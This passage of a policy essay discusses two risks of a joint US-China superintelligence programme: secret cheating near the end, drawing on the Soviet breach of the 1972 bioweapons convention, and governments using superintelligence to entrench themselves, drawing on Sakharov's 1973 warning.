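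Cheating is a serious danger even between two states that watch each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention against biological weapons that had no inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up a large secret network of laboratories to develop them, which it ran for nearly two decades. In a joint AI programme, cheating would become more tempting as both states got closer to superintelligence. Early on, a secret sprint might take years and be easy to notice, but near the end it might take weeks. The states might then be unable to achieve the 42 per cent chance of discovery that was enough in the example.

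The bargain could also make both governments harder to remove. In August 1973, two months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed their agreement, Andrei Sakharov told foreign journalists in Moscow that a thaw in relations would be dangerous if the Soviet Union stayed a closed society, because the West would be helping an unaccountable government grow stronger. The worry is stronger with superintelligence, which could help a ruler watch opponents, censor them and replace soldiers who might refuse an order. Each partner would probably ask the other not to interfere in its domestic affairs. Beijing would then have promised not to object if an American president used superintelligence against opponents at home, and Washington would have promised to ignore the treatment of Chinese dissidents.
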